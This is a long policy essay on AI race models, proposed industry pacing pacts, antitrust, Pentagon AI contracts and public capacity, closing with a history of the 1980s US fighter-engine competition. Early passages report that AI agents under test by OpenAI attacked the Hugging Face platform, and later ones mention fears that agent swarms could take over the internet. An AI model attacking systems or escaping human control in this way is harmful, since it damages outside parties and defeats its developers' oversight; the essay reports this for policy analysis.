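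Armstrong's model also leaves out some of the danger, because only the winner can cause a disaster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although OpenAI had not won any race. If every company can cause a serious accident, each new company adds a source of accidents even if it doesn't hurry the others. In Armstrong's model, the careless team loses everything in a disaster, and in *To regulate or not* (2019), a related race model, the risk falls on the careless team alone. In reality, much of the damage might fall on people outside the company, which would then be more tempted to neglect safety than either model implies.

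The assumption that safety always slows development is weaker. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, slowed its broader development and stopped work on its next-generation Astra model. More care beforehand might have saved OpenAI time. Some safety work also improves the product, since customers prefer a model that follows instructions. The assumption fits best where a precaution only causes delay, as when a company holds back a finished system for more tests.

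Newer models add conditions to the case for cooperation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its fixed resources towards speed, which supports cooperation. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas in Armstrong's model ignorance is the safest condition.

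The disagreement probably comes from timing. The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't respond to one another, so knowing more about each other only tempts them to race. Firms that can respond need to see whether their rivals are keeping to a slower pace, just as companies in the earlier repeated game found it harder to hold out when deals were secret. If that is right, a government that wants companies to slow down together should want them to know more about each other, and one that wants to divide them should want them to know less.

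*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also splits the pressure to race into three parts: a company's impatience, the harm its accidents would do to others, and the contest itself. A merger or a pact could ease the last two, but a company without rivals would still be impatient.

People seem to respond to competition as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it also built up a risk to the player's winnings that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all drove unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk alone could not explain them. The experiment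 was very different from decision-making in a company, and its players risked only their own winnings.

### Competitors in the companies' safety policies

The leading companies publish policies on the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, and two of these policies take rivals' actions into account. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

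OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's new position resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which the leader can be as cautious as its lead allows. A company far ahead can pause, but one that is a few weeks ahead would lose first place by doing so. This conflicts with the purchasing argument, because a government that wants to be able to replace any provider wants several of them to be nearly level, and then none has enough of a lead to pause. If the lead changes hands as often as Emil Michael at the Pentagon believes,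 a company would rarely be far enough ahead to pause.

OpenAI's clause limits how far it can lower its safeguards, because they must stay stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. Companies that followed the same clause could not be the first to lower their safeguards, so a decline would have to start with a company that had no such rule. But the least careful company's safeguards would then determine how far the others could lower theirs. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the clause's conditions were met, when it had a commercial reason to find that they were.

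A company that can't bind its competitors has good reason to write such clauses. Supporters of cooperation can cite them as evidence that the companies expect to be less careful in a close race than in a joint slowdown.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a joint slowdown in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.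 He wants them to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he arrived at his prediction.

The first of three steps in Amodei's plan is for each company to give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. The evaluators would come from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Bank supervisors already work inside banks on similar terms. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and asked governments to require it of its competitors.

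The race model shows why an agreement needs checking. Without one, the two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5. Each has an expected payoff of 0.25, because it wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases. If both keep an agreement on full safety, each expects 0.5. But if one team secretly cuts its safety to about 0.82 while the other keeps its word, the cheater wins two times in three and expects 0.54, while the honest team expects 0.33. The cheater gains little, but a team that suspects the other of cheating has reason to cut its own safety too. An evaluator who can see the real safety levels gives both teams a reason to keep the agreement.

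In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In Holland & Knight's examples, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate might have to pass specified safety tests before the company developed it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. An agreement among competitors to hold back output can be illegal in the United States whatever its motive, so Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow waiver for coordination on safety measures, while Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes permission to discuss joint limits on the pace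 of development. Miller's version is much broader, because the companies compete mainly on the pace of development.

Amodei proposed agreements among companies as a supplement to law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which opposes the plan, quotes him as saying that regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective method, since it also covers unwilling companies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in parallel because passing laws takes time.

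The race model supports his preference for covering everyone. Suppose three teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1. With no pact, the risk of disaster is 67 per cent and each team expects a payoff of 0.11. If two teams keep to full safety and the third acts in its own interest, the third cuts its safety to about 0.69 and wins 63 per cent of the time. Even this partial pact reduces the risk of disaster to about 19 per cent. The two members expect 0.19 each, which is better than in an open race, but the outsider expects 0.44, so every company would like the others to sign first. There may also be many outsiders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and says that several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns.

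The last step is to try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, and points to a tension in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. It also casts doubt on whether anyone could verify a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators working inside an American company could tell the difference, but Beijing seems less likely to let them into Chinese companies.

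By November, Amodei was asking mainly for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists five elements of his proposal: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing with the power to block a model, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to keep AI from developing its own successors without human intervention, and powers for regulators to stop training or release above certain capabilities when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic also acted alone, putting off the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and beginning a trial of a 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successor. Despite the change to Anthropic's policy in February, these steps show that a company can hold back without a pact, but six weeks is far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped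 to gain.

### The race to the top

Rivalry can also reward safety, as Amodei himself has argued for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". A careful company publishes safety techniques that others can copy, attracts talented people who want to work somewhere responsible, and gives the public better information for judging the industry. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some good practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

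If he is right, a pact could do harm. Companies that all follow the same standard can't win recruits by exceeding it, and officials can't look to a stricter company to judge whether a stricter standard is practical. OpenAI's commitment to embedded evaluators, which followed Anthropic's, offers some support for his argument. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. He also suspects that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care.

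Amodei concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that his strategy contains a tension. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it leads, but a strong leader also speeds up the whole field. Competition for staff and customers seems to favour precautions that outsiders can see and that take little time, such as publishing a risk report. It does much less to encourage a long delay, because the delay hurts the company at once and a recruit can't easily tell whether it was necessary. The case for supervised cooperation is therefore strongest for pacing, and weaker for safety research and public reporting, where companies can gain by doing more than their rivals.

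### Who gains from a pact

Amodei's critics suspect that a pact among the leading companies would mostly protect those companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic is winning and preparing to go public. Il Foglio sees a standard case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company voluntarily accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", the smugglers and preachers who both favoured bans on selling alcohol, and says that here one person plays both parts. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

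The American Conservative adds that only rich, established companies could easily meet heavy regulation. It also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years. Amodei's motives can't settle the matter, because his proposal could protect Anthropic even if he is sincere.

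Whether a pact protects the leaders depends largely on its terms. If one company is six months ahead of the next and everyone agrees to develop at half speed, the laggard needs a year to reach the leader's current level. The leader keeps its position for longer, and both save money. If they instead agree to stop at a certain capability until they can meet a safety standard, the leader gets there first and has to wait while the laggard catches up, unless it meets the standard before then. Agreeing to this kind of checkpoint is stronger evidence that the leader values safety more than its lead. Checkpoints are harder on small companies if the tests are expensive, though a government could pay for the tests.

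A pact also changes the balance of power between the companies and the government. A waiver that covers "safety" might cover use limits too, since Anthropic regards its limits on military use as safety measures. Four companies that could lawfully agree on those limits would be much harder for the Pentagon to replace, and people who distrust the Pentagon might welcome that. If the waiver excludes use limits, the government can keep playing the companies against one another over military use while they cooperate on testing and pace.

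Supervision creates a conflict of interest, because the government is also the companies' customer. If it sits in on their talks and can withdraw their legal protection at any time, it has a lot of power over them. It could use that power to insist on more testing, or to get safeguards removed from the models it buys. Separate offices, published agreements and legal protection that only a court or legislature could end would make it harder for the government to get safeguards removed, but also harder for it to act quickly if the companies began to use their talks to fix prices.

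## The case for law and public capacity

Whether a government supervises a pact or bargains with the companies separately, it can privately change what it asks of them, and the arrangement lasts only as long as the people who made it want it to. Critics of both methods want legislatures to write the rules and the state to have enough expertise and equipment of its own to enforce them.

### Why contract terms don't last

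The US military's rules for AI increasingly come from agreements with individual suppliers, which Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, calls "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Tillipman points out that such an agreement binds only the parties that sign it. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that Anthropic's refusal to supply an unrestricted model therefore cannot constrain the government, which will get one from another company. He thinks only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president.

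Terms can also change during a contract. The Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company a two-year contract in July 2025, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). Six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts within 180 days. OpenAI later tightened its own Pentagon terms within days of announcing them, after a public backlash, and no legislature voted on either change.

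A supplier has few ways to enforce the terms it does get. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that thinks the government has broken them usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. The Pentagon reportedly makes many of its AI deals as Other Transaction agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules, and even this claims process applies to them only if the parties have agreed to it. The company can try to withdraw its model, but by then the use it objects to has already happened, and it may not be able to withdraw at all. Tillipman cites a report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

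A very large buyer's terms can spread beyond one supplier. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Defense Department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and that its requirements can become de facto rules outside the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has already proposed a similar "any lawful" requirement. But these are the terms the buyer wants, and they can't restrain the buyer.

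Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) finds the same gap at the international level. Summits and regulators have produced voluntary frameworks, so contract negotiators decide whether AI may kill without human oversight or watch a whole population. The binding treaties on nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research took decades of diplomacy, and Chatham House expects contracts to keep filling the gap until a crisis forces a change. National limits may come sooner, because a legislature can bind its own army without a treaty.

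### The worked example with a law

In the opening example, A and B each get 60 if both keep their use limits and 50 if both accept the government's terms. If only one accepts, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing, so both accept.

Suppose a law now forbids companies to sell the military a model without the limits. If nobody can break the law, both companies keep the limits and each gets 60. Neither has to trust the other, expect many more rounds of business, or find out what the other has signed. Adding more rivals makes no difference, whereas in the earlier example a company facing four rivals had to be about 96 per cent sure that each would keep the limits.

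Companies do break laws, so the penalty matters. If a company that accepts has a one-in-four chance of paying a fine of 240, accepting costs it 60 on average:

| | B holds | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| A accepts | 40, 0 | −10, −10 |

Holding is now better for A in both columns, as it is for any expected penalty above 50. With an expected penalty between 40 and 50, the choice becomes a stag hunt. Below 40, both keep accepting and treat the fine as a cost of business.

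The one-in-four chance is the weak point, because the executive branch would normally bring such a case, and here it is the customer that wants the limits gone. Rozenshtein therefore suggests rules for the buyer as well as the sellers. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and under what conditions, say what companies must or must not build into them, and require public reports on how the military uses them.

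Congress could also outlaw certain kinds of domestic surveillance. "All lawful purposes" would then no longer include them, and a company that accepted the Pentagon's terms would not be agreeing to them. Current law allows a lot. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI action plan, told Persuasion that agencies can often buy commercial data about Americans, and that analysing the data doesn't count as surveillance under the relevant national security laws. AI makes this data much more useful, because an agency no longer needs a human expert to analyse it.

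A law can just as easily make holding unlawful. If Congress required providers to sell to the military for all lawful purposes, both would have to accept and would get 50 each. The government would get its way even with only one provider, so it wouldn't need rivalry. Rozenshtein opposes forcing companies to take part in work they object to, but he accepts that Congress might decide against Anthropic on the substance, for example because autonomous weapons could reduce casualties in some situations. People who want law because they expect it to preserve the companies' limits are also betting that legislators will vote for those limits.

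### Safety talks before there is a law

Some opponents of an antitrust exemption still want the companies to talk about safety. Hanley and Rao want to structure those talks as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". In Amodei's plan, by contrast, agreements among the companies would work alongside legislation.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes how officials could oversee such talks under existing law. Companies can ask the Department of Justice to review a planned collaboration before it begins. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly stated that well-designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, as distinct from prices, output and business plans. AI companies could presumably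 likewise warn each other about ways to get round a model's safeguards.

The 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. A statute that set the pace would avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the law separately, with no agreement among them for antitrust law to forbid.

People in this camp disagree about how much new law is needed. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that the companies want immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and an end to state laws. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies and that enforcers should use them immediately. She also wants Congress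 to consider compulsory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Enforcers can use existing law without waiting for new legislation, but liability mostly takes effect after harm has occurred, and Amodei and others fear accidents that no court could put right.

### Decades of outsourcing

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the military's dependence on AI companies to decades of government outsourcing. During the Second World War, government planners allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages for the companies that made weapons. From the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly outsourced technology development and shed its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases, because it expected commercial competition to be faster and cheaper. When defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the industry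 consolidated into a handful of firms, competition dwindled and costs did not fall.

On this account, the government gave up its own capacity because it was counting on competition, then lost that competition as sellers consolidated. Outsourcing may not have caused the consolidation, since falling budgets would have closed factories whoever owned them, but it left the government with less capacity of its own to use when there were fewer sellers.

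Toh and Mullins see the same pattern in Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find targets with AI. Google withdrew the next year after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract. The Pentagon was able to replace a supplier, but Palantir now owns the resulting platform, the Maven Smart System, which taxpayers paid to develop, and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that every US combatant command uses it.

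The models from Anthropic and OpenAI are only some of the tools inside Maven, Palantir's platform. The Pentagon could swap one for the other and still depend on Palantir just as much, so competition between model makers does not reduce that dependence.

Palantir's executives want less government involvement in how the military gets its technology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Shyam Sankar of Palantir has argued that the threat from China requires speed and deregulation, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, has published 7,000 words calling for similar changes. Toh and Mullins don't want a full break with commercial suppliers, and they accept that rebuilding public capacity will bring inefficiencies and upfront costs. The two sides differ mainly on how much delay and spending the government should accept in exchange for independence.

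### What a government would need of its own

Governments first need staff who can evaluate AI models. These evaluators could run the same tests on every provider's model, which would give officials the comparisons that yardstick competition needs. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would let either government agencies or organisations they license do the testing, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Unlike licensed private testers, civil servants don't depend on the companies for fees, but the government they work for may be one of the companies' customers.

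Governments also need expertise after they buy a system. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the categories a vendor's software uses to flag threats soon appear in briefings and influence command decisions. The engineers who choose those categories often lack military or regional knowledge. Officials who can't build or question such a system will tend to accept its categories, whichever company supplied it.

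A government also needs rights to its data and to the interfaces between systems. The Air Force keeps some aircraft for more than fifty years, and the Mitchell Institute (2021) asks how it can know what data rights it will need in forty. The rights it buys in the first contract shape its options for decades. In a January memo quoted in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026), Hegseth demands systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity". The Pentagon therefore accepts this part of the argument, and it needs these rights to swap models as quickly as it wants.

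The most expensive step is for a government to own models or the computers that run them. It could run open-weight models on its own machines or pay for a model of its own. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

Interfaces and public models protect a buyer against different problems. In the earlier purchasing example, Anthropic could demand up to 40 from a department that valued Claude at 100 and the next-best model at 90, with a switching cost of 30. If open interfaces cut the switching cost to 10, Anthropic could demand only 20. If the department instead had a public model worth 70 already installed, Anthropic could still demand 30. The public model would add no protection once the switching cost had fallen to 10.

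If every private provider insists on the same terms, and open-weight models are left aside, good interfaces don't help because there is nobody to switch to. The providers could then demand up to 100, but the public model would limit them to 30. The public model is therefore mainly insurance against suppliers acting together, which is also why Congress once paid for a government armour plant.

### Slow legislatures

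Congress may never pass the law. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes a "pacing problem", in which technology changes too quickly for legal systems to keep up. Khan concedes that even popular bipartisan bills now fail. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Yet Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

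Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for limits on military use of AI in the 2027 act. Laws are hard to pass, but they are also hard to undo, which helps people who want lasting control. Hegseth changed the terms for every AI supplier with a memo, but he would have needed a majority in both houses to change a statute.

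A worse problem is that lawmakers may write a rule that doesn't cover the harm they meant it to address. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the duty may not cover the Hugging Face attack because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches.

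Legislators can avoid some of these errors by writing a broad rule and letting an expert agency apply it. The agency needs experts to do this, so the case for law depends on public capacity. Such a rule also gives officials discretion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* finds that a regime based on judgments of risk could give companies better incentives than cruder limits, for example by rewarding safer but less efficient methods, but that government malice or incompetence could damage it more easily. Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* starts from the problem that Congress can't foresee every choice an agency will make. Its title refers to the Senate's power to approve appointments and treaties. A similar power over AI would let legislators judge large deployments one at a time.

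### Lagging behind the companies

Public bodies also have far less money than the companies they would check. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has $10 million in funding, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. That is a hundredth of the value of Anthropic's five-year deal with Accenture.

A government that tried to build the best model in the world would probably fail. Evaluating companies' models costs much less, though it requires access to them and enough skill to test them. Britain's AI Security Institute already does this work, and *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, draws on the institute's December 2025 report on frontier AI. A public fallback can also weaken a supplier's bargaining position even if it is clearly inferior, as the model worth 70 did above.

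Data is one area where the state is ahead. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office manages data from 800 sources for about 3 million users. Toh and Mullins want the rebuilding of public capacity to concentrate on data. This looks like the right place to start, because the companies can't get most military data unless the government gives it to them.

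### Fewer checks on the state

The most serious objection is that a state with its own capacity no longer needs anyone's agreement. Fisher notes that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse or tell the public, and that a fully automated institution would lose both restraints. A company that can refuse to serve an automated army is a much weaker check than soldiers who can refuse orders, but it is still a check. In the worked example, a public model is equivalent to a supplier that always accepts, so A and B could both hold out forever without changing what the government did.

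Law can provide the missing restraint only if Congress and the courts know about the conduct they are meant to limit. The Brennan Center finds that the public lacks even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they work. According to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, President Trump told federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House when Congress requests information about their work.

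In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns against putting frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Leicht would divide control between civilian and intelligence agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Evaluators could report to Congress as well as to the Pentagon, and a civilian agency could run the public computers. Each division would make the system slower to use in an emergency.

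The order of the steps also matters, because a government that gets its own models before the law limits their use gains independence from the companies without accepting any constraint in return. By November 2026 the administration had asked for the $46 billion, but Congress was still negotiating the defence act that might contain the limits, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*.

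## What rival suppliers have won for governments: engines, missiles and weapons laboratories

A government that has not yet built its own capacity depends on its suppliers, as armed forces long have. Several times, armed forces have paid to keep a second supplier in business. The best-documented case is the 1980s contest over fighter engines, in which the US Air Force spent years setting up a competitor to a company it no longer trusted.

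### Dependent on Pratt & Whitney

In 1970 Pratt & Whitney beat General Electric (GE) for the contract to develop the F100, the engine of the new F-15 fighter. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987) describes what followed. Drewes, an Air Force colonel, wanted to give the service a story to be proud of, but he is frank about its mistakes.

The Air Force wanted the F-15 in service by November 1974. It asked for an engine with the most thrust at the least weight, and it put that engine into production before Pratt had finished developing it. In 1975 it chose the same engine for the F-16, a single-engine plane. From then on it relied on Pratt for every high-performance fighter engine it expected to need.

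The F100 performed so well that pilots flew in new ways, changing the throttle setting far more often than planned. The engine was designed for 1,765 full-throttle changes over its life, but actual use would have meant 10,360. The repeated heating and cooling cracked turbine blades. The F100 also suffered from stall stagnation, in which disturbed airflow chokes the engine and the pilot has to shut it down and restart it in flight. F-15 pilots had reported 223 of these stalls by July 1977.

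Pratt replied that the engine met its specification and that the Air Force would have to pay for anything more. Pratt had a point, because its contract set no durability standard for these throttle changes, although the same Air Force division included one in a bomber engine contract with GE four months later. An earlier clause had obliged Pratt to correct deficiencies, but the Air Force gave it up in 1975, when Pratt was claiming several hundred million dollars for inflation and said that hardship was close to driving it out of business. The Air Force could not let its only supplier fail, so Pratt's weakness evidently helped it win the concession.

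Relations became so bad that Air Force officers once met Pratt's engineers at an airport hotel in Atlanta without telling the company's senior managers. The officers thought the managers were delaying technical fixes while haggling over money.

### Paying for a rival

GE had been adapting its engine for the B-1 bomber to fit fighters, at first with its own money. In November 1977 the general in charge of the Air Force's fighters complained that his whole force depended on one engine. GE's project needed only $30 million to $40 million to continue, but senior officers would not take that from other programmes. Their staff eventually found $41 million that Congress had given the Navy for an engine and the Navy had not spent. The two services divided it, and in March 1979 the Air Force signed a contract with GE. Drewes says that nobody then seriously expected GE to compete for orders. The Air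 Force wanted a proven engine in reserve and hoped that having one would make Pratt more helpful.

Pratt fought the plan in Congress, with help from members from its home state, Connecticut. Then five-month strikes at two of its subcontractors, starting in April 1979, left the Air Force 90 to 100 engines short at the worst point in 1980. The strikes weren't Pratt's fault, but they united the generals behind a second engine.

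Luck also helped GE compete. In 1981 President Reagan revived the B-1 bomber, which the government had not been planning to build. GE's bomber and fighter engines shared a core, so the bomber programme paid for much of the tooling and repair equipment that the fighter engine would also need. One colonel on the programme thought GE's fighter engine could not have competed without these savings.

In December 1982 Pratt made an unsolicited offer of almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price with several warranties, and said the deal would save the government about $3 billion. It had refused to offer such terms in 1977 and 1978, when it had no competitor for these orders. General Lawrence Skantze, who championed the competition, pointed out that the warranties would start only after the government had paid to complete several improvements. The Air Force turned Pratt down because it expected a better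 deal from open bidding.

### The 1984 split

The Air Force asked both companies to quote prices for all, three quarters, half and a quarter of an order of about 2,000 engines over six years. Each engine had to be free of defects for three years or 1,000 flight hours, and its hottest parts had to last eight years or 3,000 throttle cycles. The company would pay if an engine fell short.

The companies also had to hand over the technical data that would let the Air Force buy spare parts from others. Pratt made only about a fifth of the F100's parts and added overhead and profit to the price of the rest. In one case it asked $2,469 for a nozzle assembly that another manufacturer offered for $1,395. The contest therefore let the Air Force introduce competition among the subcontractors as well.

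The two bids were comparable for the whole order, but Pratt tried to make a split unattractive. If it won even one engine fewer than the total, the price of its warranty rose to about three times what officials expected the covered problems to cost. GE's warranty became cheaper as its share fell. In February 1984 the Air Force split the first year's 160 engines, giving GE 120 for the F-16 and Pratt 40 for the F-15. Pratt nearly got none, and the defence secretary and the Air Force secretary had to be persuaded that giving it a share would keep the competition going.

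The *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition*, published that April by GAO, Congress's auditor, found the decision reasonable but also found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force justified the extra cost by citing the savings it expected from later rounds, more responsive contractors, and two factories that could expand in a war.

The later rounds were close. Pratt cut its warranty prices, and GE's share fell to 54 per cent in the second year. Pratt took 55 per cent of the work for 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*, and 138 of the 231 engines ordered for 1990, according to the same newspaper's *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*. From 1985 to 1990 the two companies split the work almost evenly. Drewes had seen early on that the Air Force could discipline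 whichever company was ahead by shifting work to the other. Once GE had most of the work, Air Force auditors began to find problems at its main plant, and some officers feared that GE would become as hard to deal with as Pratt had been.

### What the Air Force got

*Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2007), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, compares costs for the first four years of competition with the Air Force's own baseline estimate. Buying the engines cost nearly 30 per cent less than expected, running and maintaining them cost about 16 per cent less, and their total lifetime cost was about 21 per cent lower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* rated the competing engines twice as good as the original F100 for reliability and ease of maintenance. A later article in the magazine, *Thinking About an “Engine War”*, says that reliability, more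 than price, had been the main goal.

Competition did not produce all of these results. The baseline was a forecast, and nobody knows what Pratt would have charged for an improved engine if GE had stayed out. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a RAND study (Camm and Glennan, 1993), lists the low technical risk of modifying existing engines among four reasons for the success. The B-1 programme also bore costs that would otherwise have fallen on the contest. Even so, Pratt's behaviour is strong evidence that rivalry mattered, since in 1982, with a competition approaching, it offered terms it had refused a few years earlier.

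More than six years passed between the general's complaint and the first order for GE's engine, even though GE already had a suitable design when he complained. A government that starts looking for a second supplier only after a dispute begins may not have one ready until the dispute is over.

### Why a second source costs money

A second supplier adds to a buyer's costs in two ways. The buyer has to get another product developed, tested and supported, which costs much the same whether it buys a hundred units or ten thousand. Splitting the order also means that each company makes fewer units, so its workers and managers get less of the practice that lowers costs. The buyer accepts these costs in the hope that the two companies will cut their prices to win a larger share of the order.

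An invented example shows how large the cut must be. Suppose that the average cost of an engine falls by 10 per cent every time a company doubles the number it makes, and that one company making 1,000 engines has an average cost of $10 million. Two companies making 500 each then have an average cost of about $11.1 million. Suppose also that setting up the second company costs $900 million, whatever the size of the order. In millions of dollars:

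| Engines | Cost from one company | Cost from two, before any saving from bidding | Setting up the second | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3,086 | 3,429 | 900 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,111 | 900 | 18% |
| 4,000 | 32,400 | 36,000 | 900 | 12.5% |

For 1,000 engines split evenly, the buyer spends an extra $1,111 million on lost learning and $900 million on setting up the second company. Bidding has to cut the $11,111 million bill by $2,011 million, or 18 per cent, before the buyer gains anything. A larger order spreads the set-up cost over more engines, but the lost learning remains, so the required saving never falls below 10 per cent. An uneven split loses less learning, so if one company makes 750 of the 1,000 engines and the other 250, the required saving is about 17 per cent.

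Drewes had doubts about volume for this reason. The Air Force's forecast of $3 billion in savings assumed that it would buy 250 aircraft a year, but the budget allowed for fewer than 160. An assistant secretary of the Air Force who had defended the contest told Congress that buying 50 transport-aircraft engines from two suppliers probably wouldn't make sense. The companies may also stop bidding hard if the buyer always keeps both in business, since neither can lose everything.

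The Pentagon has bought several kinds of missile from two companies at once, but estimates of what it saved vary widely because it is hard to work out what a single supplier would have charged. If a missile cost 90 when the second company began production and 75 some years later, competition appears to have saved 17 per cent. But if the first company's costs were already falling and would have reached 81 by then anyway, competition saved only 7 per cent. The faster an analyst assumes those costs would have fallen, the smaller the estimated saving, and the contracts alone can't show which assumption is right.

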